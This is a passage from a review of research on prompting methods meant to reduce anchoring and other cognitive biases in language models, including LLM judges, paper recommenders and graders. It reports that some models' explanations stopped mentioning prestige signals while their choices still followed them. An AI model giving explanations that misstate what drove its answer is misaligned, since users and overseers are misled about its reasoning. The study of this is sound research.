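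A single question can therefore change the apparent direction of the effect. If the change in the index had a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, a test with 12 questions would reliably detect only an average change of about 0.12 or more. The experiment is good evidence that none of these prompts removed most of the anchoring, but it is too small to rank them or to show whether any of them slightly reduced or increased anchoring.

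The ignore instruction did clearly reduce anchoring on one question, which asked how many likes an Instagram post by the auction house Sotheby's would get. Posts on earlier Mondays had averaged 3,078 likes, and the anchors were staff predictions of 2,228 and 3,928, 1,700 apart. On GPT-4o, the gap between the answers fell from 575 to 268 likes, or from 34% of the gap between the anchors to 16%. On GPT-4, it fell from 1,141 to 703, or from 67% to 41%.

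This shows that the instruction could have an effect, but across the other 11 questions, the average index with the ignore prompt rose from about 0.82 to 0.95 on GPT-4o and from 0.90 to 0.93 on GPT-4. Even before any debiasing, GPT-4o gave the predictions much less weight than usual on the Instagram question. An instruction to disregard a number may work better when the model does not rely heavily on that number in the first place, but one question is far too little to establish that.

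### Showing both anchors

Lou and Sun's fifth strategy follows the common advice to gather information from several angles before deciding. They put both the low and the high anchor in one prompt and compared GPT-4's answer with its answer to a prompt containing neither.

On 8 of the 12 expert questions, the two answers were very close. In all 8, one anchor was above the answer GPT-4 gave without anchors and the other was below it. On the other 4, both anchors were above that answer, and GPT-4's answer moved well away from it. Lou and Sun concluded that collecting hints from many angles can reduce anchoring in practice.

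A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 may have averaged the two anchors. In all 8 successful cases, their midpoint is exactly the number in the first hint. For Ottawa, the midpoint of 60 and 76 is 68, the previous Sunday's temperature. But GPT-4's answer without the anchors was also almost exactly the first hint on all 12 questions. Ignoring both anchors would therefore give nearly the same answer as averaging them, so we can't tell from these 8 questions which GPT-4 did.

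The other four can, because there the midpoint is not the first hint:

| Question | First hint | Anchors | Midpoint of anchors | GPT-4's answer with both | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views of a Little Big Town video | 234,700 | 384,700 and 534,700 | 459,700 | 453,543 | 346,060 |
| Views of a Sugarland video | 4.21 million | 5.01 and 5.81 million | 5.41 million | 5.69 million | 7.22 million |
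| Temperature in London (°C) | 16 | 20 and 24 | 22 | 22 | 23 |
| Letter "a" in a tweet by Ascot racecourse | 6 | 10 and 14 | 12 | 10 | 5 |

GPT-4's answers moved most or all of the way from the first hint to the midpoint, and past it in one case. If GPT-4 had ignored the anchors, its answers would have stayed near the first hint. The fit is not perfect, since GPT-4 answered 10 for the tweet, which is both the lower anchor and the average of all three numbers. Still, the pattern looks much more like averaging than like resistance to the anchors.

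Averaging can be useful when the anchors together point to a good answer. On three of these four questions, the answer with both anchors was closer to the outcome than the first hint was, though only slightly for the Little Big Town video. On the fourth it was further away. Someone who adds a counter-anchor to cancel an existing one has to know roughly where the centre should be, and so has less need of the model's estimate.

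The anchoring index can't measure this strategy either, because putting both anchors in the prompt leaves no separate high and low versions to compare. The only available tests are how far the model's answer is from the one it gives without the anchors, and how accurate it is.

### How much weight an expert deserves

The staff predictions were fictitious, but nothing in the prompt revealed this, so a model that took them seriously was responding to what looked like a forecast by someone who worked on the game. Yasseri and Reher's human players also responded more strongly to the invented predictions than to factual anchors.

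Some weight on the prediction is therefore reasonable, but GPT-4's mean weight without a debiasing prompt, 0.88, is high. Suppose the model combines its own forecast with the expert's and their errors are independent. A weight of 0.88 on the expert then gives the most accurate result only if the model's errors are typically about 2.7 times as large as the expert's. This is plausible for the weather, where an expert may have seen a forecast and the model knows only last week's temperature, but hard to believe for share prices and exchange rates, because it is usually difficult to forecast them better than a recent market price does.

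The experiment therefore shows heavy reliance on a stranger's forecast, and part of that reliance is probably a bias. All four strategies failed for a user who wants an independent second opinion.

### The SynAnchors comparison

Aksoy and another reviewer, O'Sullivan (2025), asked for tests on a wider range of models. Huang, Bie and colleagues provide some such tests in their paper on anchoring with synthetic data. They compared debiasing methods on two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a new set of 100 questions called SynAnchors.

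The AI model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions, and human annotators filtered them and looked up the true values. In 60 comparison questions, the tested model first answers whether a quantity is higher or lower than an anchor, and then estimates the quantity. One such quantity is the amount of water the world's avocado growers use each year. The true value is 6.9 billion cubic metres, and the anchors are 3.65 billion and 10.85 billion. The other 40 questions begin with an irrelevant number. For example, a question about the number of trees in the Amazon rainforest begins with a statement that there are 939 socks in a drawer.

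The annotators deliberately chose questions that were unlikely to appear in models' training data. Owusu and Feldman found in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026) that confident models are less affected by anchors, so anchoring is probably more common on these questions than on everyday ones.

Huang, Bie and colleagues tested four changes to the prompt:

- A caution prompt: "Interpret the question carefully and think cautiously."
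- Added knowledge, meaning a relevant fact that does not give away the answer. For a question about plastic waste from British homes, the fact was that the UK has about 27.8 million households.
- Self-improvement, a form of reflection. After the model answered, a further message said, "Please rethink the above answer and give a more accurate answer."
- A two-phase prompt. It asked the model to set its own criteria before accepting any reference value, and to consider, "How would I assess this if no reference value is provided?" The model could write up to 128 tokens of reasoning, and a final message asked for a more accurate answer based on those thoughts.

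The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model counted as anchored, under the cut-offs described earlier.

| | Llama: comparison | Llama: irrelevant number | Llama: all | Qwen: comparison | Qwen: irrelevant number | Qwen: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 38.3 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| Caution | 38.3 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 46.7 | 37.5 | 43.0 |
| Added knowledge | 43.3 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 38.3 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
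| Self-improvement | 36.7 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 48.0 |
| Two-phase | 19.0 | 33.3 | 24.7 | 34.5 | 50.0 | 40.8 |

General encouragement did not help. The caution prompt slightly raised the totals on both models, and self-improvement, which asks for a better answer without saying what was wrong with the first, raised them further. On Qwen, self-improvement increased the share of anchored comparison questions from 43.3% to 55.0%. When the model tried again, its first answer was still in the conversation and may already have reflected the anchor.

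The two-phase prompt had the best result, but only on comparison questions. There, the number of anchored questions fell from 23 to 11 on Llama and from 26 to 20 on Qwen. The average anchoring index also fell, from 0.394 to 0.305 on Llama and from 0.463 to 0.344 on Qwen, so the improvement was not just because questions slipped slightly below the cut-off. On irrelevant-number questions, the count rose from 11 to 13 on Llama and from 14 to 20 on Qwen, which is why Qwen's total hardly changed.

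The best-supported finding is that the two-phase prompt reduced anchoring on Llama's comparison questions. That fall is about 2.4 standard errors if the questions before and after are treated as separate samples, while Qwen's fall and rise are about 1.0 and 1.4. A question-by-question analysis would be more sensitive, but it would need the individual results.

It is also unclear which part of the two-phase prompt helped. The standard instructions in this experiment told the model to answer concisely and avoid full sentences, which left it almost no room to reason. The two-phase prompt gave it room to write, asked for criteria, told it to think without the reference value, and asked for a second answer. Self-improvement also asked for a second answer and did not help much, so the extra turn alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. But the comparison doesn't show whether the request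 for criteria helped or whether the model only needed room to reason.

The wording may explain the poor results on irrelevant-number questions. "Reference value" accurately describes the anchor in a question such as "Is it higher or lower than 3.65?" but is an odd term for the number of socks in a drawer. A model searching the prompt for a reference value may give the sock count more attention than it otherwise would. Huang, Bie and colleagues did not test this explanation.

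Added knowledge looks like the least successful strategy. On Llama, the share of irrelevant-number questions that showed anchoring more than doubled. The added fact often contains a number, such as 27.8 million, which could act as a second anchor. But the doubling shows that added knowledge increased anchoring only if the control prompts also contained the added fact. Otherwise, any change due to the fact would count as anchoring, even if it brought the answer closer to the truth.

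Two methods that go beyond the prompt did little better. Fine-tuning on unbiased conversations lowered the total to 33.3% on Llama and 37.0% on Qwen. These figures understate its effect, because the total still includes the original results for the questions used in training. DoLa, which picks tokens by contrasting an early layer of the model with the final one, produced totals of 37.5% to 40.0% across the two models. This was no better than the original prompt on Llama and at most two points better on Qwen.

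### Where the anchor acts inside the model

Huang, Bie and colleagues also looked for where the anchor influences the calculation. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and each layer updates the model's internal representation of every token. The researchers ran ten questions on which this model was anchored (six comparison questions and four with irrelevant numbers) in three ways each.

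The first run was normal. The second added noise to the representations of the important tokens, including the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower", which disrupted the answer. The third repeated the noisy run but restored the original representation of a single token at a single layer. If this moved the predictions back towards those of the normal run, the restored token mattered at that layer.

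On the comparison questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered, but not clearly more than the subject of the question. Their influence appeared only before the middle layers. The model's own first reply, "higher" or "lower", had almost no effect on its later estimate. Huang, Bie and colleagues describe the anchoring as shallow and suggest a prompt could dilute it by adding more balanced information.

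The evidence doesn't fully support this suggestion. A transformer's layers can copy information from one position in the text to another, so the anchor's own position may stop mattering by the middle layers because later positions already contain its influence. In that case, the effect would not be shallow. The analysis also covered only questions where anchoring occurred, so it can't show what differs when a model resists an anchor. If dilution were enough, added knowledge should also have helped more consistently than it did.

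Their other evidence comes from models trained to reason before answering. They used an LLM judge (a language model that scores other texts) to check how often DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor in its written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it less often on questions where its answer was not anchored. Reasoning about other things may have weakened the anchor's influence, or the anchor may have been less useful on questions the model could already answer.

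Of the 11 models, the two reasoning models had the lowest totals, 22.0% for Qwen3-235B and 25.0% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, was close behind at 27.3%, and it was anchored slightly less often than DeepSeek-R1 on the questions with irrelevant numbers.

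## Telling the model to ignore a cue or warning it about a bias

The ignore prompt in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* did not stop models from following forecasts by supposed experts, but its wording was ambiguous and the forecasts looked like real evidence. Later studies used clearer instructions, whose effects ranged from none to eliminating an accuracy loss entirely. In one case, the same instruction produced both results in the same model.

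### What the model must do to comply

A prompt can tell the model to ignore a cue ("Ignore the previous score") or warn it about a bias ("Beware of anchoring"). Many prompts also state the criteria for the decision ("Judge only by the rubric"), which can be done without mentioning a cue. These are three different instructions, though prompts often combine them.

A model ignores a cue completely only if it gives the same answer it would have given without the cue. It has no such answer to compare against, because the only prompt it received contains the cue. It must either estimate the cue's influence and subtract it, or reach its answer from the rest of the prompt alone. Both are easier when the cue is a number on its own line than when it runs through the whole text, as a writing style does.

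A bias warning requires the model to work out more than an instruction to ignore a cue does. The model has to find the part of the prompt that could cause the bias, then judge in which direction and how far it would move the answer. The students in Wilson and colleagues' phone-book experiment failed because they misjudged how large a correction to make. Some warnings don't even indicate the direction. A warning about order bias, for example, doesn't specify whether the model tends to favour the first option or the last.

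Stated criteria tell the model what to do rather than what to avoid, and the model doesn't have to find the cue. But the cue can still affect how the model applies the criteria. For example, a model acting as a judge may rate an argument as less clear if it has seen a low earlier score.

All three add tokens to the context window but leave the cue there, where it can still affect every later token. Models are trained to follow instructions, so the added tokens can weaken the cue's influence, but they won't necessarily cancel it. The instruction's position may also matter. Because of the causal mask, an instruction placed after the cue can change how later positions use the cue, but not how the model processed the cue itself. None of the studies below compared placing the instruction before the cue with placing it after.

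The cue that a prompt tries to counteract can have a large effect. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) examined how anchors change the probabilities of a model's possible answers, not just its final answer. Kapetanovic and colleagues did something similar with GPT-4.1 as it scored a piece of creative writing out of 5. Without an earlier score in the prompt, the model gave the digit 5 a probability of 93%. When the prompt included an earlier score, nearly all the probability moved to the digit 4.

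### Earlier scores in front of an LLM judge

Companies often use LLM judges in loops. The judge scores a draft, someone revises it, and the judge scores the new version with the old score still in the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the acceptance threshold. The control prompt contained the task, the text and a rubric of scoring criteria. The biased prompt added metadata saying that the text was a revision and giving the attempt number and an earlier score. The prompt presented this score as genuine, but the researchers had drawn it at random from values below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

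The block lowered the average score for all eight models, clearly for seven of them. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell by 14.4 percentage points.

The researchers then tried two added instructions on GPT-4.1, using a single summarisation task. One, a form of chain-of-thought prompting, asked the model to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before scoring. They call the other a warning, but it combined an ignore instruction with stated criteria. It told the model to judge solely by the rubric and disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata, and added, "Metadata MUST NOT influence your judgment."

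| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Shift | Rise in score per extra point of earlier score | Tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 | 515 |
| Chain of thought | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 | 606 |
| Ignore instruction | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 | 546 |

Neither the chain-of-thought instruction nor the ignore instruction reduced the shift. Chain of thought made it 48% larger and used 17.7% more tokens. The ignore instruction changed the shift by 0.03, which is within the margin of error, and used 6.2% more tokens.

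The ignore instruction had one large effect, which was to stop the size of the earlier score from influencing the new one. Under the original prompt, the new score rose by 0.27 points for every extra point in the earlier score. This slope measures nearly the same thing as the anchoring index, so a tester who compared only high and low anchors would have concluded that the instruction had eliminated the bias.

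If the relationship is roughly linear, an earlier score of 1 lowered the mark by about 0.8 points under the original prompt, while an earlier score of 3.9 lowered it by about 0.05. With the ignore instruction, the drop was about 0.45 in both cases. The instruction therefore reduced the drop when the earlier score was very low, but increased it when the text had only just missed the threshold.

A fixed penalty remained, and the experiment doesn't show what caused it. It may have come from the presence of any earlier score, or from telling the model that this was a second attempt. On the piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the model was told only that the text was a revision, and to 4.36 with the full block.

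### The same instruction on a classification task

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested both instructions on data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. Humans had labelled each message compliant, drifting or prohibited. For 219 messages that an older classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label as the earlier verdict.

| Prompt | Accuracy without the wrong label | Accuracy with it | Change (points) | Correct answers that changed to the wrong label |
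|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.26% | 68.49% | −7.76 | 17 of 167 |
| Chain of thought | 68.04% | 62.56% | −5.48 | 20 of 149 |
| Ignore instruction | 74.43% | 74.43% | 0.00 | 7 of 163 |

Here the ignore instruction removed the whole 7.76-point loss, leaving an average change of zero. The 95% interval for that change is wide, from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6, but the improvement over the original prompt is statistically significant. Seven correct answers still changed to the wrong label, so at least seven wrong answers must have become right to bring the average to zero.

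Chain of thought reduced the loss slightly, but it also made GPT-4.1 less accurate when no earlier label was present. Its accuracy with the wrong label was the lowest of the three.

The older classifier had mislabelled another 222 messages, and for these the earlier verdict was the classifier's actual mistake. Under the original prompt, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the mistakes when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. The ignore instruction raised these figures to 29.7% and 22.5%, and chain of thought raised them to 36.9% and 22.5%. Both instructions doubled the share of mistakes that GPT-4.1 corrected when it saw the label, but showing the label still reduced corrections by about a quarter under the ignore instruction and about two fifths under chain of thought.

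These messages were probably harder, and a real classifier's mistake is likely to be more plausible than a random label. Either could make the label harder to ignore.

### Why the scoring and classification results differ

The results for the two tasks may be less contradictory than they look. In both, the ignore instruction largely removed the pull towards a *particular* earlier verdict. In the scoring task, the slope fell to zero. On the 219 messages, the wrong label raised agreement with that label by 7.3 points without the instruction and by 0.9 points with it.

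The fixed penalty that remained in the scoring task has no obvious equivalent in classification. A judge that becomes harsher overall can lower a score, but the labels "compliant" and "drifting" are not points on a scale in the same way. The metadata's other contents also seem to have mattered little in classification. On the 222 harder messages, describing the task as a revision without showing the old label left the correction rate almost unchanged, at 23.0% compared with 21.6%.

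A label is also a coarser measure than a score. If the metadata lowers the probability of the right label from 90% to 60%, a model that picks the most probable label still answers correctly, and the test detects no bias. A continuous score can show a much smaller shift. Some of the instruction's success may therefore come from making the shift too small to change the label, even if some bias remains.

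The simplest explanation is that the scoring test used only one text. Across all eight models, the metadata lowered scores by an average of 0.34 points for factual answers and only 0.05 for code reviews, so the choice of text could matter a lot. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore don't recommend either instruction for general use.

### Prestige in paper recommendations

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested instructions against several cues at once. They wrote 250 computer science research questions and had each model recommend one of ten candidate papers for each question. The prompt showed each paper's title and abstract, its venue (the journal or conference that published it), its citation count, and its authors' affiliations and h-indices. An author's h-index is the largest number h for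 which h of their papers have at least h citations each.

In the main comparison, the researchers swapped this metadata between high-prestige and low-prestige papers and left the titles and abstracts alone. They counted a flip whenever the model recommended a different paper after the swap. They tested a neutral prompt and two others:

- The mild instruction asked the model to consider only technical contribution, methodology and relevance. It told the model not to consider author fame, institutional prestige, h-index or citation counts.
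- The strong instruction began with the words "CRITICAL INSTRUCTION" and told the model to ignore all prestige signals, including publication venues. The model was to judge solely by the soundness, rigour and relevance of the research in the abstract.

The table gives flip rates in per cent. The individual rates for the strong instruction are recalculated from each model's average over the three prompts.

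| Model | Neutral | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.2 | 26.0 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.6 | 32.0 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.8 | 32.4 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 49.0 | 42.5 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.6 | 53.6 | 44 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.0 | 54.8 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6 | 65.2 | 51 |
| All eight | 44.2 | 41.9 | 31.4 |

The strong instruction cut the flip rate by an average of 12.9 points, to 31.4%. Most of the improvement came from the small open-weight models, whose rates fell by about 18 points on average. The three commercial models, which Jinadu and colleagues describe as frontier models, improved by about 5 points on average. GPT-5.4 improved by only about 1 point, or 3 questions out of 250. Developers have since released stronger models, and the researchers ran these three without extended reasoning.

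The mild instruction backfired on the frontier models, raising their combined flip rate by 3.9 points. This increase was statistically significant for the group but not for any single model. Among the five open-weight models, the combined rate fell by 5.7 points.

The wording of the instructions may explain why. In a pilot on three small open-weight models, venue was the strongest of the five prestige signals and affiliation had almost no influence. The mild instruction named affiliation but not venue, so a model that followed it literally could still rely on venue, and might rely on it more once the other signals were ruled out. But the strong instruction also differed in its emphasis and its focus on the abstract, so the experiment can't show that naming the venue caused the difference. The pilot also didn't include any of the frontier models.

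Random variation complicates all these figures. Jinadu and colleagues ran each combination once, at the models' default settings, and did not report how often a model changes its recommendation when the prompt stays the same. Two of the ten papers may suit a question almost equally well, so a model could switch between them by chance. An instruction could reduce flips by making the choice more predictable, without reducing the influence of prestige, and the mild instruction could have increased flips by making the choice less predictable.

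Random variation alone probably changed no more than roughly 11.6 to 15.5% of recommendations. That is how often the frontier models changed their recommendations when the researchers inflated the prestige of mid-tier papers instead of swapping metadata, and those changes include any effect of prestige as well as random variation. The rates of about 20% under the strong instruction are above that range, which suggests that prestige still had some influence.

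The strong instruction barely reduced how often the eight models' responses changed when prestige was inflated, from 21.8% to 21.0%. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that prompting helps against swapped prestige but not against inflated prestige. But if most of these changes were random to begin with, the instruction had little bias to remove.

The models' explanations were a poor guide to their choices. With the strong instruction, the share of explanations that mentioned a sign of authority fell by about three quarters, from 31.6% to 7.6%, while flips fell by less than a third. The instruction also told the models to justify their choice *exclusively* by the research content, and they could comply with that part just by leaving prestige out of the explanation. A user who judged the instruction by the explanations would overestimate its effect.

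Venue and citations can be real evidence of a paper's quality, especially for a model that sees only the abstract, so some reliance on them is defensible under the neutral prompt. But if the user explicitly tells the model to ignore them, any reliance on them is a failure to do what the user asked, whether or not they are informative.

### Writing style in grading

Writing style is harder to ignore than a venue or a citation count because it has no separate place in the prompt. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer with grammatical errors, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, while trying to keep the content the same. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded every version from 1 to 10.

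The prompt contained a detailed rubric and two ignore instructions. One told the model not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation or writing style, and the other told it not to penalise informal language or non-standard English. Both models still gave lower marks to the rewritten essays:

| Change to the essay | Marks lost: Llama 3.3 | Marks lost: Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
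| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

The penalty for informal language was also similar from essay to essay. With Llama 3.3, its standard deviation across the 20 essays was only about 0.45 marks, so a few heavily penalized essays can't explain the average.

Jadhav and colleagues treat this as a failure of prompt-based debiasing and suggest that the bias lies too deep for a prompt to override. But every prompt contained both instructions, so the experiment shows only how much bias remained with them in place. Without a condition that left them out, the instructions may have halved the penalty, increased it or had no effect.

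The mathematics and programming answers lost almost nothing. Only one of their twelve comparisons was statistically significant, with Qwen taking 0.40 marks off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. This may be because a model can check whether x = 4 is correct however the student explains it, or because the marks had little room to vary, since both models gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks. Either way, the results don't show that the instructions worked better on these subjects.

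For essays, it is also less clear that style should not affect the mark. Rewriting an essay in slang may make its argument less precise, and only the research team checked that the content had stayed the same, so some of the lost marks might reflect real differences in the argument. The smaller penalties for grammatical errors are harder to defend, because the instructions told the models to disregard grammar and spelling.

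### Warnings that name the bias

Sumita and colleagues reported an encouraging early result in November 2024. They borrowed two prompts from research on paid online workers. SoPro (social projection) instructs the model to answer as it believes most people would, and AwaRe (awareness reminder) is a warning about bias.

They tested the prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using a benchmark of six biases in which a model compares pairs of answers to the same question. The table shows four of these biases, and a score of 0 means no measured bias. The majority opinion score is the share of pairs in which the model preferred the answer the prompt described as more popular. The score for its own answers is the share in which the model preferred the answer the prompt marked as its own. The order score is the share in which the choice changed when the answers swapped places, and is the sum of two scores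 that the researchers report separately. The length score is the share of longer answers chosen, minus one half.

| Model and bias | No mitigation | SoPro | AwaRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: majority opinion | 0.524 | 0.955 | 0.260 |
| GPT-3.5: its own answers | 0.076 | 0.014 | 0.052 |
| GPT-3.5: order | 0.242 | 0.258 | 0.236 |
| GPT-3.5: length | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.119 |
| GPT-4: majority opinion | 0.214 | 0.255 | 0.142 |
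| GPT-4: its own answers | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| GPT-4: order | 0.152 | 0.151 | 0.153 |
| GPT-4: length | 0.031 | 0.024 | −0.011 |

Sumita and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that AwaRe mitigates these biases and SoPro has little effect. AwaRe clearly reduced the influence of majority opinion, by half in GPT-3.5 and by a third in GPT-4, but its other effects were small or mixed. It did not reduce the total order effect in either model, and GPT-3.5 favoured longer answers slightly more with the warning than without it. SoPro reduced GPT-3.5's preference for its own answers more than AwaRe did. SoPro did worst on majority opinion, which is unsurprising because it asked the model to answer like the majority and the prompt then included the majority's opinion.

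The remaining two biases were a preference for answers with irrelevant details attached and a change in judgment when the prompt used the models' real names. The irrelevant details had almost no effect even before mitigation. AwaRe slightly reduced the effect of real names in GPT-3.5 but not in GPT-4.

AwaRe may have succeeded with majority opinion because, unlike the other cues, it appears in the prompt as a separate sentence that the name of the bias (the bandwagon effect) identifies. Order is a property of the whole prompt, so the model can't leave it out. The warning also doesn't give the direction of the bias, which was mostly towards the first answer for GPT-3.5 and towards the second for GPT-4. With AwaRe, GPT-4's preference for the second answer became slightly stronger.

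The score for majority opinion can also mislead. It doesn't count pairs in which the model chose *against* the stated majority both times, so an overcorrection would look like an improvement.

A more recent study found larger benefits from warnings, but its design favoured them. In *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, 937 yes/no questions. They added a sentence suggesting an answer and attributing that answer to the user, a news article or everyone else. A separate reasoning model, QwQ, then wrote a warning for each biased prompt that explained the bias and encouraged critical reflection.

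With the warning, average accuracy rose for all five models, and for GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 it exceeded the level reached without any biasing sentence. Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues attribute this to more reflective reasoning. But the suggested answer was always wrong and each question had only two possible answers, so a warning that cast doubt on the suggestion also hinted at the correct answer. A model could score 100% by always rejecting the suggestion, without reasoning any better. The researchers did not test warnings on correct suggestions or on prompts without a suggestion, so the gain above the original level may come from this hint.

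Their results do provide some evidence that identifying the cue matters. QwQ recognised appeals to everyone else's opinion almost perfectly and appeals to recent news nearly as well, but it usually classified the user's opinion as no bias. The warnings also helped least against the user's opinion. But that opinion had the largest effect on accuracy to begin with, so it may simply have been harder to counteract.

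### Which features go with success

Naming the cue has the best support. AwaRe worked best where the name of the bias identified a sentence in the prompt, and the paper-recommendation prompt that named every main prestige signal did better than the one that left out venue. Naming a cue could make it more prominent, but that risk doesn't seem large for numbers, because Kraishan's instruction to restate every number slightly lowered anchoring in five of seven models.

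The evidence for stating criteria is weaker, because the tests never separate criteria from an instruction to ignore the cue. The prompt that succeeded on the 219 compliance messages included both, but so did the mild prompt that backfired on frontier models and the grading prompt that left large penalties for informal essays. Criteria may help when they direct the model to specific material, such as the abstract of a paper. A test of this would compare the criteria alone, the ignore instruction alone, both together and neither, each with and without the cue.

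Results also tended to be better when the answer was categorical. Brown and colleagues' line about unreliable reviews, which reduced harmful flips, was also tested on a verdict rather than a score. Instructions were less successful in the numerical tests. The ignore instruction left GPT-4.1's total shift in place, and the one in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* left most of the gap between high and low anchors. But choosing one of ten papers is also a categorical task, and the best instruction still left a flip rate of 31.4% there. Part of the apparent advantage of categorical answers may come from measurement, since a small shift can change a score without changing a label.

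To ignore a cue, a model also needs something else to base its answer on. For the invented quantities in Bose's experiment, gpt-oss-120B had only the anchor, and telling it to disregard the anchor could not have given it the knowledge it lacked. But a compliance judge can still read the message, and a model recommending papers can still read the abstracts.

These conditions limit the usefulness of ignore instructions, because a user who can name and locate a cue precisely can often delete it. The instruction is most useful when the cue has to stay in the prompt, for example when a judge needs a document's history for one part of its task but should score the current version independently.

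## Asking for reasoning or principles before the answer

A user who can't tell which part of a prompt might bias the model can still ask it to reason before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) or to state principles first (principle-based prompting). Both methods can improve accuracy on science questions. In tests on cognitive biases, they have sometimes reduced the bias, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made it worse.

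### How written reasoning could weaken or strengthen a cue

The hope that reasoning first will reduce bias comes partly from dual-process theories in psychology, which attribute many biases to fast, intuitive judgments that slower deliberation can correct. If a model's written reasoning works like deliberation, more of it should mean less bias. But even in people, effort does little to reduce the effect of an anchor that someone else supplies. Neither the payments in the wheel-of-fortune experiment nor Epley and Gilovich's warnings helped much.

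A more mechanical argument is that reasoning gives the answer more to depend on. A model that answers directly has to get from the prompt to the first token of its answer in one pass through its layers. If it writes reasoning first, each token becomes input for the next, so it can recall facts, calculate in steps and use the results. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split this process into two stages:

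P(reasoning and answer | question) = P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question and reasoning)

The model sees the question, including any cue in it, both when it writes its reasoning and when it answers, so a cue can shape the reasoning and also affect the answer directly. Asking for reasoning first helps only if the reasoning is less biased than a direct answer would have been and the final answer follows it.

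Wan and colleagues found that a model's reasoning often supports the answer it already favoured. They studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured each model's initial leaning by the probabilities it gave when answering directly. When Mistral-7B leaned strongly towards one answer to a commonsense question, its reasoning was shorter, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options and was more likely to support that answer. These questions contained no biasing cue, but if an anchor had already shifted the initial leaning, reasoning of this kind would preserve the shift.

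Longer reasoning can also give irrelevant material more chances to influence the answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant probability statements. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85 to 90% as its reasoning grew longer. It sometimes reached the simple answer and then returned to the distractors. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, so this is not true of every model.

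Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, likewise found that accuracy declined with longer reasoning when prompts contained distractors. The extra length may partly result from the model being confused. Gema and colleagues' result for Claude is stronger evidence, because it also appeared when they set the amount of reasoning themselves.

Reasoning first can also increase order effects. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated the position bias of four small models with and without chain-of-thought prompting. With it, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen 3 8B it went from 0.31 to −1.14, a larger bias in the opposite direction. Reasoning also generally made the models' choices less random, which may have exposed preferences that noise had partly hidden.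 An earlier score also influenced Kapetanovic and colleagues' GPT-4.1 judge more when the judge reasoned first.

### From step-back prompting to supplied principles

Principle-based prompting tries to control what the model writes first. The best-known version is step-back prompting, which Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Take a Step Back*. It has two steps:

1. Abstraction. The model turns the question into a more general one and answers that, for instance by stating the relevant law.
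2. Reasoning. The model applies the general answer to the original question.

In one of their examples, the model must work out what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas when its temperature doubles and its volume increases eightfold. The model first states the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V is volume, T is temperature, and n and R stay constant here. It then calculates that the pressure falls to 2/8, or a quarter, of its original value. For a question about which school someone attended in the autumn of 1954, the more general question is about that person's whole education.

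On high-school physics questions, step-back prompting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-2L from 66.4% to 73.2%, while ordinary chain-of-thought prompting gave 65%. In chemistry, step-back prompting raised accuracy from 70.9% to 81.8%. With GPT-4, its advantage over chain of thought was much smaller. Step-back prompting scored 84.5% in physics and 85.6% in chemistry, compared with 82.9% and 85.3% for chain of thought. These 2023 results come from questions without a biasing cue, so they are evidence about accuracy only.

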